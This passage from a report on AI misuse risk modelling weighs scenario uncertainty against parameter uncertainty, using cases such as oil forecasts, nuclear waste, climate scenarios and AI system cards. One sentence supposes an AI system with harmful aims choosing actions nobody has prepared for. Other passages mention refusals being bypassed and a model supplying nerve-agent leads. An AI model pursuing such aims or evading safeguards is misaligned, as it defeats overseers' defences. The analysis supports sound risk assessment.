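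Using all the scenarios made the forecast more cautious. The 90% range tripled in width, to $20–$92. But most of the added width was toward higher prices, and the actual price of $13 still fell just below the 1st percentile. One of the forum's other scenarios had been fairly close to what happened.

### Buried nuclear waste

Draper, Pereira and colleagues (1999), in *Scenario and parametric uncertainty in GESAMAC*, studied both uncertainties using a computer simulation of radioactive material moving from underground to the surface. They looked at the maximum dose of iodine-129 that people there would receive. Including scenario uncertainty raised the average predicted dose and widened the range around it. An analyst who studied only the parameters would therefore have made the site look safer and better understood than it was.

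The wider range is good evidence that scenario uncertainty was worth including, but knowing only that the range widened isn't enough to tell which source is larger. For example, if parameter uncertainty has a variance of 9 and scenario uncertainty has a variance of 1, adding scenario uncertainty makes the range about 5% wider. If the variances are swapped, the range becomes more than three times as wide.

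### Modellers who read the same scenario differently

Linkov and Burmistrov (2003), in *Model Uncertainty and Choices Made by Modelers*, reviewed three scenarios from an International Atomic Energy Agency exercise in which modellers worked separately on the same problems about the contamination of fruit. Where the modellers found a scenario unclear, their first predictions differed by as much as seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. After they met several times to discuss their assumptions, their final predictions differed by one to three orders of magnitude, depending on the scenario. Linkov and Burmistrov estimate that parameter uncertainty may have contributed a little over one order of magnitude.

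The modellers were all working on the same scenario, so this case doesn't show that scenarios mattered far more than parameters. They differed in how they interpreted the scenario and which approximations they made, which Linkov and Burmistrov call "modeler uncertainty". Discussion reduced this uncertainty, apparently by several orders of magnitude. A longer list of scenarios would not have reduced it, and might have given the modellers more descriptions to misread.

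The same thing happened on a smaller scale when Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts misread the question about ransom payments. Clearer wording removed much of the gap. In both cases, an analyst who saw only the first answers could have mistaken the effect of a badly written question for deep uncertainty about the world.

One modeller who misunderstands the problem can also widen the range between the highest and lowest predictions by several orders of magnitude, even if everyone else agrees. The later agreement doesn't prove that the final predictions were accurate, since people who discuss their assumptions can settle on the same wrong one.

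### An estimate of deaths from bioterrorism

For AI, the easiest figures to compare are in Righetti's model of attacks by lone wolves. If AI helps with both laboratory work and planning, his 90% interval runs from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths a year, a factor of about 250 that comes entirely from uncertain parameter values. Changing the scenario so that AI can also help to identify dangerous viruses raises his central estimate from 14,000 to about 50,000, a factor of 3.6.

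Parameter uncertainty is clearly larger here, but comparing 250 with 3.6 exaggerates the difference, because 250 covers almost a whole distribution while 3.6 is only the distance between the middles of two distributions. The variance formula used for the nested simulation makes them comparable. If the base-10 logarithm of deaths is roughly normally distributed, each case has a variance of about 0.56. With equal weights, the variance between the two cases is about 0.08, so the choice between them accounts for about 12% of the total variance.

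Adding Righetti's baseline, which assumes no new help from AI, as a third case with equal weight raises the share to about 38%. The analyst has widened the question from "how much will a very helpful AI model add?" to "will AI help much at all?" without any change in the evidence.

All three cases also concern the same kind of attack. Righetti points out that anthrax and biological attacks by states need separate analysis, so his interval doesn't cover uncertainty about which kind of attack AI would make more likely. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an equal chance that AI will enable either lone-wolf epidemics or one other kind of attack, and that the intervals for the two are equally wide. Scenario uncertainty would then match parameter uncertainty if the two central estimates differed by a factor of about 29. A gap that large would not be surprising between a contagious virus and anthrax,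 which doesn't normally spread from person to person, but Righetti doesn't estimate it.

The width of the interval can also mislead readers about how well the cases can be compared. Uncertainty about how many people would attempt an attack applies whether or not AI helps to identify viruses. If the true number is ten times Righetti's estimate, deaths are ten times higher in both cases and the ratio stays the same. His model may therefore be much better at estimating the factor by which one capability increases deaths than at estimating the number of deaths.

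The reviewers' estimates let us compare people using the same model. With AI help in the laboratory and in planning, the median reviewer expected 8,000 deaths a year (550 to 250,000). Righetti expected 14,000, only 1.75 times as many. But the reviewers had read his draft first, so their estimates are more like those the fruit modellers made after their meetings than those they made before. Independent teams starting from a one-page description of the attack could easily have disagreed by much more.

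### What the cybercrime models allow

Murray and colleagues come closer to having the numbers for a full comparison because they simulated each of nine scenarios separately and measured all the harm in dollars. An analyst could put the nine results into the variance formula but would have trouble interpreting the answer.

The formula suits mutually exclusive scenarios, but SaferAI's nine can all happen in the same year, so there is no uncertainty about which one is true. The remaining uncertainty is about how much harm comes from attacks that aren't on the list, and the nine simulations contain no information about that.

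It does make sense to ask a narrower question, whether AI's effect differs more between scenarios than it is uncertain within one. Expected damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. But the estimates for eight of the nine came from simulated experts, who were less uncertain than the human ones, especially at higher levels of AI capability. If their ranges are too narrow, differences between scenarios will seem to account for too much of the total variance. For example, suppose the variance between scenarios and the true variance within them are both 0.25, each half of the total. If the simulated experts give ranges half as wide as they should be, the estimated variance within scenarios falls to about 0.06, and the share from differences between scenarios rises to 80%.

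A tenfold difference in uplift between two scenarios could also come from the estimation method, since estimates from human and simulated experts sometimes differed by more than that on the same scenario. SaferAI's results show how the calculation could be done, but not which uncertainty is larger.

In Anterola and colleagues' estimate of cyber damage, scenario uncertainty seems larger than parameter uncertainty, the opposite of Righetti's ranking. Moving from public access to vetted users cuts the added harm by a factor of about 210, while the 90% interval for the world's cybercrime losses spans only a factor of ten. But that interval covers just one of the model's inputs. The multipliers for access are assumptions without ranges, and giving them realistic ranges could make parameter uncertainty much larger. Access is also the developer's decision, so it is much less uncertain for the developer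 than for an outsider trying to predict it.

None of these three AI models has a formal breakdown of total uncertainty into scenario and parameter uncertainty. Another AI study may include one, but the figures from these three don't establish which uncertainty is larger, and each comparison above needed assumptions that the researchers hadn't made.

### When each is likely to be larger

This evidence doesn't support the claim that scenario uncertainty usually dominates. In the oil forecast it tied with model uncertainty, and in Righetti's model it was smaller than parameter uncertainty. The nuclear waste study shows that scenario uncertainty mattered, and the fruit exercise measured something else. There are also too few cases to support the opposite claim, and they aren't a random sample, because researchers are more likely to run several scenarios when they already suspect that the choice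 of scenario matters.

Which uncertainty is larger depends on how the analyst sets up the problem, in ways that are partly predictable. The most obvious factor is the breadth of the scenario set. An analyst can raise the scenarios' share of the uncertainty by adding an extreme case, such as the $121 oil price, or reduce it to zero by keeping only one scenario. An agreed standard for when a set is broad enough would help, but *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018) found no consensus, even among specialists in nuclear waste, on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive.

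The time horizon matters because scenarios that start out almost the same can diverge. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts this year, and the number grows by 10% a year in one scenario and 50% a year in another. The two scenarios are equally likely. Within each, parameter uncertainty is about a factor of two in either direction, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms.

| Years ahead | Attempts with slow growth | Attempts with fast growth | Scenarios' share of variance |
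|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,500 | 5% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 7,600 | 56% |
| 10 | 2,600 | 57,700 | 83% |

An analyst could ignore the choice between these scenarios when forecasting next year, but not when forecasting the next decade. The effect is weaker if parameter uncertainty also grows with time, for instance because the growth rate within each scenario is uncertain. But the choice of scenario probably matters more for a five-year AI forecast than for a one-year forecast, and the main question about AI is often what will happen once models become much more capable.

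*Combined Estimation of Hydrogeologic Conceptual Model, Parameter, and Scenario Uncertainty* (U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2007) combined eight models of groundwater at the Hanford nuclear site in the United States with two scenarios for the future behaviour of the Columbia River next to the site. The researchers fitted the models to seven years of measurements and then predicted uranium levels over 20 years. They used the measurements to estimate the parameters and to give more weight to models that fitted well, but the measurements did not change the weights on the two river scenarios, which were based on the researchers' initial judgement.

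Past measurements often reduce doubt about parameters and models but do much less to show which future will happen, so the scenarios' share of the uncertainty grows as the data improve, even though the total falls. In the example of the simulated experts, halving the ranges raised the scenarios' share from 50% to 80%. The share would rise by the same amount if a larger trial had justified the narrower ranges. The scenarios' share can therefore be high because the parameters are well measured, or low because hardly anyone has measured them. A lack of measurement is a plausible explanation for Righetti's wide interval, since there are so few past attacks to learn from.

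Draper's other main example shows how large parameter uncertainty can be when data are scarce. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had records from 23 flights, none launched at a temperature below 53°F. The forecast for the launch was 31°F. Draper compared six equations for the probability that cold would contribute to erosion of a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint. Uncertainty about the equations' parameters accounted for about 70% of the variance, and the choice of equation for about 30%. All six equations used the same launch temperature, so the example compares parameter uncertainty with model uncertainty and doesn't measure scenario uncertainty.

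The shuttle example also shows that a good fit to existing data can be misleading, because uncertainty that is hard to see within the range of the data can become large outside it. Five of the six equations gave almost identical answers at the temperatures of past flights, but quite different ones at 31°F. A similar problem arises when an analyst fits an AI risk model to today's attackers and then uses it for a scenario in which autonomous AI agents make most of the attempts.

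Finally, the result depends on the scale of measurement. The choice between Righetti's two cases with AI help accounted for about 12% of the variance in the logarithm of deaths. If the distributions are lognormal, it accounts for only about 1% of the variance in the number of deaths, because a few very bad outcomes account for most of that variance, as they did for dollars in the nested simulation. Yet the central estimate in one case is 3.6 times that in the other, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to release a model that can identify dangerous viruses.

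## Whether scenarios should be given probabilities

Calculating how much of the total uncertainty comes from differences between scenarios requires a weight for each scenario, and changing the weights can halve that share. Analysts disagree about whether to assign such weights. Some give every scenario a probability and average the results, while others keep the scenarios separate and look for a decision that works acceptably in all of them. Another option is to prepare for the worst credible scenario.

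### Weighting and averaging

Draper uses the 1980 oil forecasts to argue that analysts should give scenarios explicit weights, because they use weights implicitly even when they don't state them. The forum behind the forecasts warned readers not to treat its reference scenario as a prediction, but Draper points out that anyone who took a range of prices from that scenario alone was in effect giving the other 11 scenarios a weight of zero.

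Draper gave a scenario less weight the more unusual conditions it needed. The reference scenario received 0.32 and each of the others 0.08 or 0.04. Nothing about the oil market implies those particular numbers, so he also tried weights between 0.2 and 0.49 for the reference scenario and reached similar conclusions. The weighted forecast still missed the actual price. He argues that it would have helped anyway, because governments and companies would have hedged more if that price had seemed unlikely instead of practically impossible.

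Draper suggests testing the weights against past outcomes when there is a long record of them. The analyst picks several past dates, forecasts what followed each one using only the data available by then, and adjusts the weights until the stated ranges contain the outcomes about as often as they should. An analyst could try this for phishing, although records from before capable AI models may be a poor guide. AI-assisted epidemics have no long record, so the test can't be used for them.

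### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists argued over the same question in 2001. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had just published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recounts that the scenarios came from six computer models and that their developers argued nobody could say how likely any scenario was.

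Two articles in *Nature* took opposite sides. Schneider (2001), in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, argued that people must assess how likely global warming is before they can combat it. Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, replied that researchers should study all potential outcomes rather than guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic was the first author of the scenarios report, so he was defending his own work.

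The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) gives the reasons for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. Schneider and others in favor thought that if experts didn't provide probabilities, decision-makers would make up their own, without the established methods for controlling bias. Those against thought that experts knew too little about the models, the parameter values and their interactions for probabilities to represent the uncertainty accurately.

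Schneider seems to have been right about what people do with unweighted scenarios, since some climate researchers treated them all as equally likely. Equal weights make a kind of future more probable whenever someone writes another version of it. Two of SaferAI's nine cybercrime scenarios involve ransomware, so equal weights would give ransomware a 22% probability. Splitting one of them into separate scenarios for schools and shops would raise that to 30%, without any new evidence about ransomware.

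The oil forecast supports his opponents' doubts about the quality of the numbers. Lempert and colleagues accept probabilities for some quantities and not others. Researchers can estimate how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases by comparing a model with temperature records going back to 1856. The social and economic forces behind emissions are harder to estimate because they change over time and depend on one another. AI risk models also contain both kinds of quantity. Repeated tests can show how often a model completes a simulated attack, but how many people will attempt a real one depends on human decisions that may change.

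Lempert and colleagues warn that people tend to treat any published distribution as a true statement of likelihood, and that decision-makers find experts' probabilities most credible when those probabilities fit the decision-makers' own values and priorities. Expert probabilities could still be better than the ones readers would invent. But if these warnings are right, publishing official probabilities may give a poor estimate more authority without replacing the politically motivated estimates that worried Schneider and those who agreed with him.

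### Decisions that hold across scenarios

Lempert and colleagues prefer to start from the available policies. In robust decision making, analysts simulate each policy in a large set of plausible futures. They look for a policy that performs well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of these futures, and then for the futures in which it would still fail. The method is meant for "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on the model, the probabilities of its inputs, or the values used to rank the results.

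Suppose a government can afford one of three programmes against AI-assisted attacks. AI may turn out to help attackers mainly with fraud or mainly with sabotaging the power grid. The table gives invented yearly losses in millions of dollars, including the cost of the programme.

| Programme | If AI mainly helps fraud | If AI mainly helps grid sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-fraud checks | 20 | 1,000 |
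| Monitoring AI services for misuse | 35 | 400 |
| Extra protection for the grid | 140 | 300 |

If p is the probability of the grid scenario, the expected losses are:

anti-fraud checks: 20 + 980p

monitoring: 35 + 365p

grid protection: 140 + 160p

Monitoring has the lowest expected loss whenever p is between about 2.4% and 51%, so an expert who puts p at 5% and one who puts it at 40% should both choose it. The government only needs to judge whether p lies in that range, not estimate it precisely.

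Lempert and colleagues report a result of this kind from earlier work on emissions cuts. The best near-term strategy depended on the probabilities of severe climate damage and a highly variable climate, but hardly at all on the other uncertainties in the analysis. The researchers could therefore leave probabilities until the end and consider only these two, showing how likely severe damage and high variability would have to be before a government should abandon the proposed strategy.

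Both approaches can use the same simulation. An analyst who averages across scenarios would run thousands of cases and report the distribution of harm. Lempert and colleagues would sort the cases by whether a policy did well or badly, then look for what the bad cases had in common. If a developer's plan to offer a model only to vetted users failed mostly in cases where someone stole the model, the developer would have a reason to spend more on security, even without knowing the probability of theft.

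Robustness depends on having a policy that does reasonably well in every scenario. Without the monitoring programme, anti-fraud checks would be best when p is below about 15%, and grid protection would be best when p is above that. The two experts would then choose differently, and the government would have to decide which to believe. Lempert and colleagues accept that probabilities are likely to be more useful when there are few ways to hedge, or when science can define the problem's limits well.

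They also admit that their method takes as much judgement as weighting does. Analysts still choose the models, the ranges and the candidate policies, and their sense of what is politically possible can affect which policies they consider. A critical reviewer should therefore ask what the analysts left out that could make the proposed policy fail.

Smith and Stern (2011) reach a compatible conclusion about climate policy. They argue that policymakers without usable probabilities can't do an expected-utility analysis, which ranks options by the probability-weighted value of their outcomes, but can still act rationally. This is convincing for a choice between a few programmes but less helpful for deciding how much to spend, since a hedge worth $10 million against a likely attack may not be worth that much against a remote one.

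### Acting on the worst credible scenario

A government that planned only for the worst case would choose grid protection, because it limits the largest possible loss to $300 million. Compared with monitoring, grid protection saves $100 million if AI mainly helps sabotage and costs an extra $105 million if AI mainly helps fraud. It therefore suits a government that wants to minimise expected losses only if sabotage is more likely than not. The case for worst-case planning is stronger when the harm is irreversible, as in a pandemic that kills millions, because an average in dollars may not reflect what people most want to avoid.

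Deciding which scenarios are "credible" also requires a judgement about probability. Suppose the government ignores any scenario with a probability below 1%. If experts put grid sabotage at 1.1%, the rule requires grid protection, but at 0.9% only fraud remains on the list and anti-fraud checks look best. A tiny change in a number nobody can measure therefore moves the government from one extreme programme to the other.

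In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five established industries (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations). They found that every one combines deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilistic assessments of the wider range of risks. A deterministic guarantee means that a design must withstand a specified event, whatever its probability.

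Touzet and colleagues want the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that developers can't yet provide strong guarantees. Engineers design an aircraft part by part, whereas the behaviour of an AI model emerges from training that its developers only partly understand. A regulator could declare an outcome unacceptable today, but a developer would struggle to prove that its model could never contribute to it.

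### Attackers who choose their route

Probabilities are harder to assign to scenarios involving deliberate attackers than to scenarios about oil prices or the climate, because an attacker who finds one route blocked can try another. Probabilities based on past attacks assume that attackers will keep choosing the same routes in the same proportions.

Suppose criminals have three ways to break into a company's network. The analyst can average the success rates using last year's shares of attacks, or assume that attackers always take the route that works best:

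fixed weights: P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

best route: P = the largest of p₁, p₂ and p₃

| | Phishing | Stolen passwords | Through a supplier | Fixed weights | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of last year's attacks | 60% | 30% | 10% | | |
| Success rate now | 30% | 20% | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| After a defence against phishing | 5% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| After a defence against stolen passwords too | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5.5% | 10% |

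With fixed weights, the defence against phishing cuts the success rate by 60%, from 25% to 10%. If attackers always take the best route, they switch to stolen passwords, and the rate falls by only a third, from 30% to 20%. In that case, reducing phishing's success rate from 20% to 5% achieves nothing until the company also deals with stolen passwords.

Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, since some know only one method and some give up. If half of them can switch freely and the other half stick to last year's pattern, the success rate falls from 27.5% to 15%. The analyst needs evidence about how easily attackers switch, which last year's shares don't provide.

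Switching also changes what an evaluation result means. Suppose a new AI model raises the success rate of attacks through suppliers from 10% to 25%. With fixed weights, this increase adds 1.5 percentage points to the overall rate, whether or not the company has defended itself against phishing. If attackers always take the best route, the increase adds nothing while phishing still works 30% of the time. After the defence against phishing, it adds five points, because suppliers have become the best route. SaferAI's nine separate risk models would not show this effect, since an attacker who gives up in one model doesn't appear in another.

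The route that best serves an attacker may differ from the one that does society the most harm. Criminals want money, so they may ignore an easy way to damage a power grid if it pays nothing. An analyst studying criminals should compare the expected profit of each route, allowing for the risk of arrest, and then estimate the harm from the one they would choose. Terrorists and hostile states may want to cause as much damage as they can, so worst-case planning is more reasonable against them. Even so, they may not know which route would do the most damage, or be able to take it.

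### Scenarios nobody has listed

Averaging, robustness tests and worst-case rules all start from a list of scenarios. Draper explains why an analyst can't avoid choosing such a list by giving some weight to every possibility. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 1,024 ways, and a fully general model would need a probability for each. Ten observations are far too few to estimate so many numbers, and every further observation doubles the number of possible sequences. An analyst therefore has to give zero weight to almost every possibility. Draper suggests starting with one plausible model and extending it in the directions that the context suggests, but someone still has to think of the right directions.

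The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* uses the term "completeness uncertainties" for omissions due to lack of knowledge, and describes them as impossible, in principle, to quantify or reduce. People can still remove particular omissions by thinking of new scenarios, but they cannot measure how many remain.

Much of this work has not been done for AI misuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) judges that methods for anticipating misuse of the most advanced models are immature, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. SaferAI listed them systematically for cybercrime, but its selection favoured familiar kinds of attack.

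### Writing catastrophes for underwriters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for extending the list of scenarios. An agency writes a detailed story about a catastrophe that has not happened. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for catastrophes that have happened, publishes the story and the numbers, and starts again with a new story. The procedure is meant to counter what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the tendency to assume that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen.

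The model for this is a US government programme on terrorism insurance, which asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at a stated wind speed. This shows that insurers can work from such a scenario, but the exercise mainly covered losses. Carpenter and colleagues also want probabilities, which are harder to estimate for an attack that has never happened.

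Their basic estimate adds up the expected yearly losses from each kind of catastrophe k:

expected loss per year = Σₖ λₖξₖ

Here λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average loss per event. A hypothetical attack with a yearly frequency of 1 in 200 and an average loss of $20 billion adds $100 million to the expected yearly loss. The frequencies don't have to sum to 1, so adding a scenario doesn't require lowering the frequencies of the others. This suits attacks that can all happen in the same year.

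Carpenter and colleagues then consider an analyst who doesn't go through this process and notices each imagined risk only with probability π. On average, this analyst's estimate is too low by (1 − π)λξ. If π is 0.2, the analyst misses $80 million of the $100 million and underestimates how much losses could vary.

That mathematical result follows almost directly from the assumptions that the underwriters' errors average out to zero and that the other analyst can't produce a better estimate. Carpenter and colleagues haven't tested either assumption in a trial. If underwriters put the frequency at 1 in 20 when the truth is 1 in 200, they overestimate the loss by $900 million a year, a much larger error than missing the scenario completely.

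Carpenter and colleagues recognise that frightening stories could inflate probability estimates and lead a regulator to ban or delay a technology without good reason. They want one group to write the stories and another, the underwriters, to estimate the probabilities, so that the underwriters can be sceptical. This helps only if the underwriters become more accurate as the stories become more extreme, which is another assumption. Reading a vivid account of a pandemic may well make them less accurate.

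The detail in the stories also makes it hard to give them useful probabilities. A bomb at one street corner at 11:00 on one particular Tuesday has almost no chance of happening. The risk comes from all similar attacks together, so the underwriters need to know which details they may vary. Carpenter and colleagues leave open how much detail is enough. Their model also assumes that catastrophes occur independently at a steady rate, although they expect real attacks to cluster, for instance after someone discovers a new software flaw.

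Carpenter and colleagues note that malicious people might also learn from published scenarios, and that an AI system with harmful aims might prefer actions that nobody has imagined and prepared for. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, but that would make it harder for other experts to check or improve them.

The procedure's estimate excludes the risk from events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who have worked through many scenarios might become overconfident and underestimate the remaining risk. Their rule is to continue as long as another round is worth more than the resources it takes, but the value of that round depends partly on a catastrophe that nobody has thought of yet. If several rounds add little, the list could be nearly complete, or the writers could have run out of ideas.

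Some of the benefit of a scenario doesn't depend on its probability. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include a step at which someone could prevent the catastrophe. In one of their stories, a terrorist asks an AI model for toxic molecules that are cheap to make from readily available ingredients, then prepares a nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory. The model's provider could watch for such requests and alert the authorities, who could check laboratories for the materials. A government could decide that this precaution is worth taking even if its underwriters never agreed on the probability of the attack. Carpenter and colleagues warn against going straight from a horrifying story to the strictest possible regulation, and say that worst-case analysis should also consider how people would respond.

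## How to report a result that depends on the scenario

Readers can judge a result only if they know which scenarios it covers, whether the analyst averages over scenarios or keeps them separate. A hospital manager learns very little from the statement "The model adds $50 million of damage a year" alone. In the invented example, that figure is the extra damage done by novices who attack hospitals with a publicly available model, compared with novices who have only a search engine.

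### What a reader needs

A report should start with the scenario: who the attackers are, how skilled they are, how they get access to the model and how they cause harm. It should also give the baseline, the measure of harm and the period. The analyst should then list the other scenarios considered and the ones left out, with reasons. Without the reasons, readers can't tell whether the analyst left out states, for example, because the model hardly helps them, which is a finding, or because there was no data, which is a gap.

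An evaluation report should then give each scenario its own interval, state which uncertainties the interval includes, and present the scenarios side by side. It should end with the scenario choices that would reverse the conclusion. In the hospital example, the $50 million estimate would fall to the regulator's limit of $10 million if there were only ten attempts a year instead of 50, or if hospital staff stopped 80% of the attacks that succeed on an undefended network. Someone who runs security for a hospital can judge whether 80% is realistic without knowing anything about simulation.

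The table shows a complete report for this example. All the values are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | Public release would add more than $10 million of damage a year |
| Actors and users | Novices with little security training who want money; 50 attempts a year |
| Access | Public online service |
| Route and defences | Break-in and extortion; hospitals defended no better than the test network |
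| Baseline | The same people with a search engine |
| Harm and period | Dollars of damage in one year; deaths not counted |
| Evidence | Trial with 800 people; success rose from 10% to 20% |
| Result | $50 million (95% interval $25–75 million; sampling error only) |
| Other scenarios | Small firms, public access: $2 million ($1–3 million). Hospitals, vetted users: $5 million ($2.5–7.5 million) |
| Left out | States and skilled criminals (no trial data); stolen copies of the model (not studied) |
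| What would reverse the conclusion | Ten or fewer attempts a year; defenders who stop at least 80% of successful attacks; access for vetted users only |
| Review date | When a more capable model comes out, or after six months |

### Why one pooled interval can mislead

Suppose the analyst gives small firms and hospitals equal weight and publishes a single 95% interval for public access. The interval runs from about $1 million to $71 million, and the average harm is $26 million. There is only about a 2.5% chance that the harm lies between $3 million and $25 million, but readers usually assume that values near the middle of an interval are the most likely. The average is far above anything plausible for small firms and near the bottom of the range for hospitals.

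A regulator might also ask how likely the harm is to exceed $10 million. The pooled answer is 50%, which is the weight the analyst gave to hospitals. With a weight of 10%, the answer would be 10%. The trial has almost no effect on this probability, although a reader would assume the trial produced it.

Pooling is reasonable when there is evidence for the weights and one decision has to cover all the scenarios. For example, a company may not know whether its next attack will be fraud or ransomware. If insurance records show that seven in ten attacks on similar companies are fraud, it can use that share to weight the two kinds of attack and set one budget for repairs. Pooling also does little harm when the scenarios give nearly the same answer. Even then, publishing the separate results takes little effort and lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

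Some developers already report their scenarios separately. A risk report from Anthropic that covers Claude Opus 4.6 has separate chapters on automated AI research and on known types of chemical and biological weapons. The chapter on automated research has its own threat model, list of safeguards and overall assessment.

### What is required and what is only recommended

Little of this reporting is compulsory. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are beginning to require some practices by law.

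The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers one way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary, but the safety and security chapter commits signatories to developing scenarios for each systemic risk, estimating the probability and severity of harm, and sending a report on each model to the EU's AI Office. The report must explain the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold.

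That last item is close to a list of choices that would reverse the conclusion, so the Code requires more on this point than most published system cards provide. But the full report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary at most, so outside researchers may never learn what those conditions are.

Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is advisory. Its draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers work out in advance who might misuse a model and for what, and publish information about how they manage the risk. In its broader framework for AI risk, NIST asks organisations to specify why they are building a system, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting will matter, according to Ziosi and colleagues. They add that developers of the most advanced models also need to consider foreseeable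 misuse as well as intended uses, and that companies have been uneven in adopting system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model and its safety tests.

STREAM (2025) is a voluntary standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Developers who follow it explain how a test relates to a threat, how they got the model to perform at its best, how people scored on the same test, and how the results led to the conclusion. This information would give readers most of what they need to judge a test score, but readers would still need other evidence to judge the risk.

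### A rating for novices, based on comparisons with experts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biological and chemical risk, which under OpenAI's policy means it could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. OpenAI assumes that one of the main obstacles for novices is practical laboratory skill, especially knowing what to do when an experiment fails. It therefore compared the model's scores on four written tests with thresholds based on experts' performance.

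| Test | Threshold | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI reports that the model passed three of the four thresholds, which is true if refusals to answer count as successes. If they count as failures, it passed two. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out, which would give about 86% on the third test in the table.

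Choosing between these rules partly means choosing an exposure pathway. For a novice who uses the public service and can't get round its refusals, a refusal is no help, so 63.3% is the relevant score. For someone who has stolen the model and trained it not to refuse, the relevant score is higher, though 90% assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly. Publishing both scores was right, and a sentence about which attacker each one applies to would have made them more useful.

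OpenAI calls the rating precautionary, suspects that the model's scores on two tests are too near the ceiling to be informative, and says that laboratory studies with people might change its conclusion. It also calls its evaluations a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting or further training could reveal more. It calls the scores that count refusals as successes a "conservative upper bound". These statements concern different sources of error, so a reader can't treat 90% as a firm limit in either direction.

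The capability assessment doesn't specify how much training the novice has, what equipment is available or how long the attempt lasts. It also doesn't estimate how much more often novices would succeed with Astra than without it. The expert thresholds can't substitute for that estimate, because a model that outscores virologists may still be little use to someone who can't carry out its advice, as the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggested for earlier models.

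### A threshold that Claude Opus 5.5 did not cross

In its public summary of the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic (2026) concludes that the model does not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which would require a model to substitute for scarce human expertise. Experts who tested the model found that it struggled to produce new ideas and sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts. It also made scientific errors that users without expertise in the area did not notice.

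The last of these weaknesses depends on the user. A team with the right training could catch the errors, so the errors are weaker evidence about a state laboratory than about an amateur. The summary doesn't specify which kind of team Anthropic had in mind, how close the model came to the threshold, or how many experts took part. It also gives no range or degree of confidence for the conclusion.

The definition of the threshold matters at least as much. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic had made its threshold harder to cross. The earlier description covered models that could significantly help attackers in general, while the newer one covers only models that can replace world-leading specialists. In its June system card, *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic judged that an earlier model, Mythos 5, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards,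 but that it didn't cross the threshold. The same finding might have been enough to cross it under the earlier description. Reporting that a model does not cross the threshold is therefore informative only alongside the definition, and any change in the definition should appear next to the result.

The conclusion about Opus 5.5 also rests partly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, which performed similarly. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. To the reviewers' knowledge, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for this threshold in May. If the tests for Mythos 5.1 missed something, the comparison could miss it in Opus 5.5 too.

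Even Anthropic needs more detail than its thresholds provide. It treats Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and the small model Haiku 5.5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and judges that none crosses the threshold for novel ones. Although the three models have the same rating, Anthropic gives Opus 5.5 broader safeguards, which also restrict biology research that could be used for good or harm, and it ran only automated tests on Haiku 5.5 in this area because that model is less capable.

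### "Could not rule out"

A third claim comes from Bengio and colleagues' list of developments since their previous report. They write that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They specify the user and the harm without claiming that the models actually provide such help.

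But "could not rule out" can describe very different evidence. Hong and colleagues' trial could not rule out a doubling of the success rate because its interval was wide. A trial with an interval from 1.9 to 2.1 could not rule out a doubling either, but it would be far more worrying. Readers need the interval, or at least a statement of whether the results suggested a benefit or the tests were too small to show one. "Meaningful" help also needs a numerical threshold, or a developer can decide what counts after seeing the result.

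### Rewriting a claim

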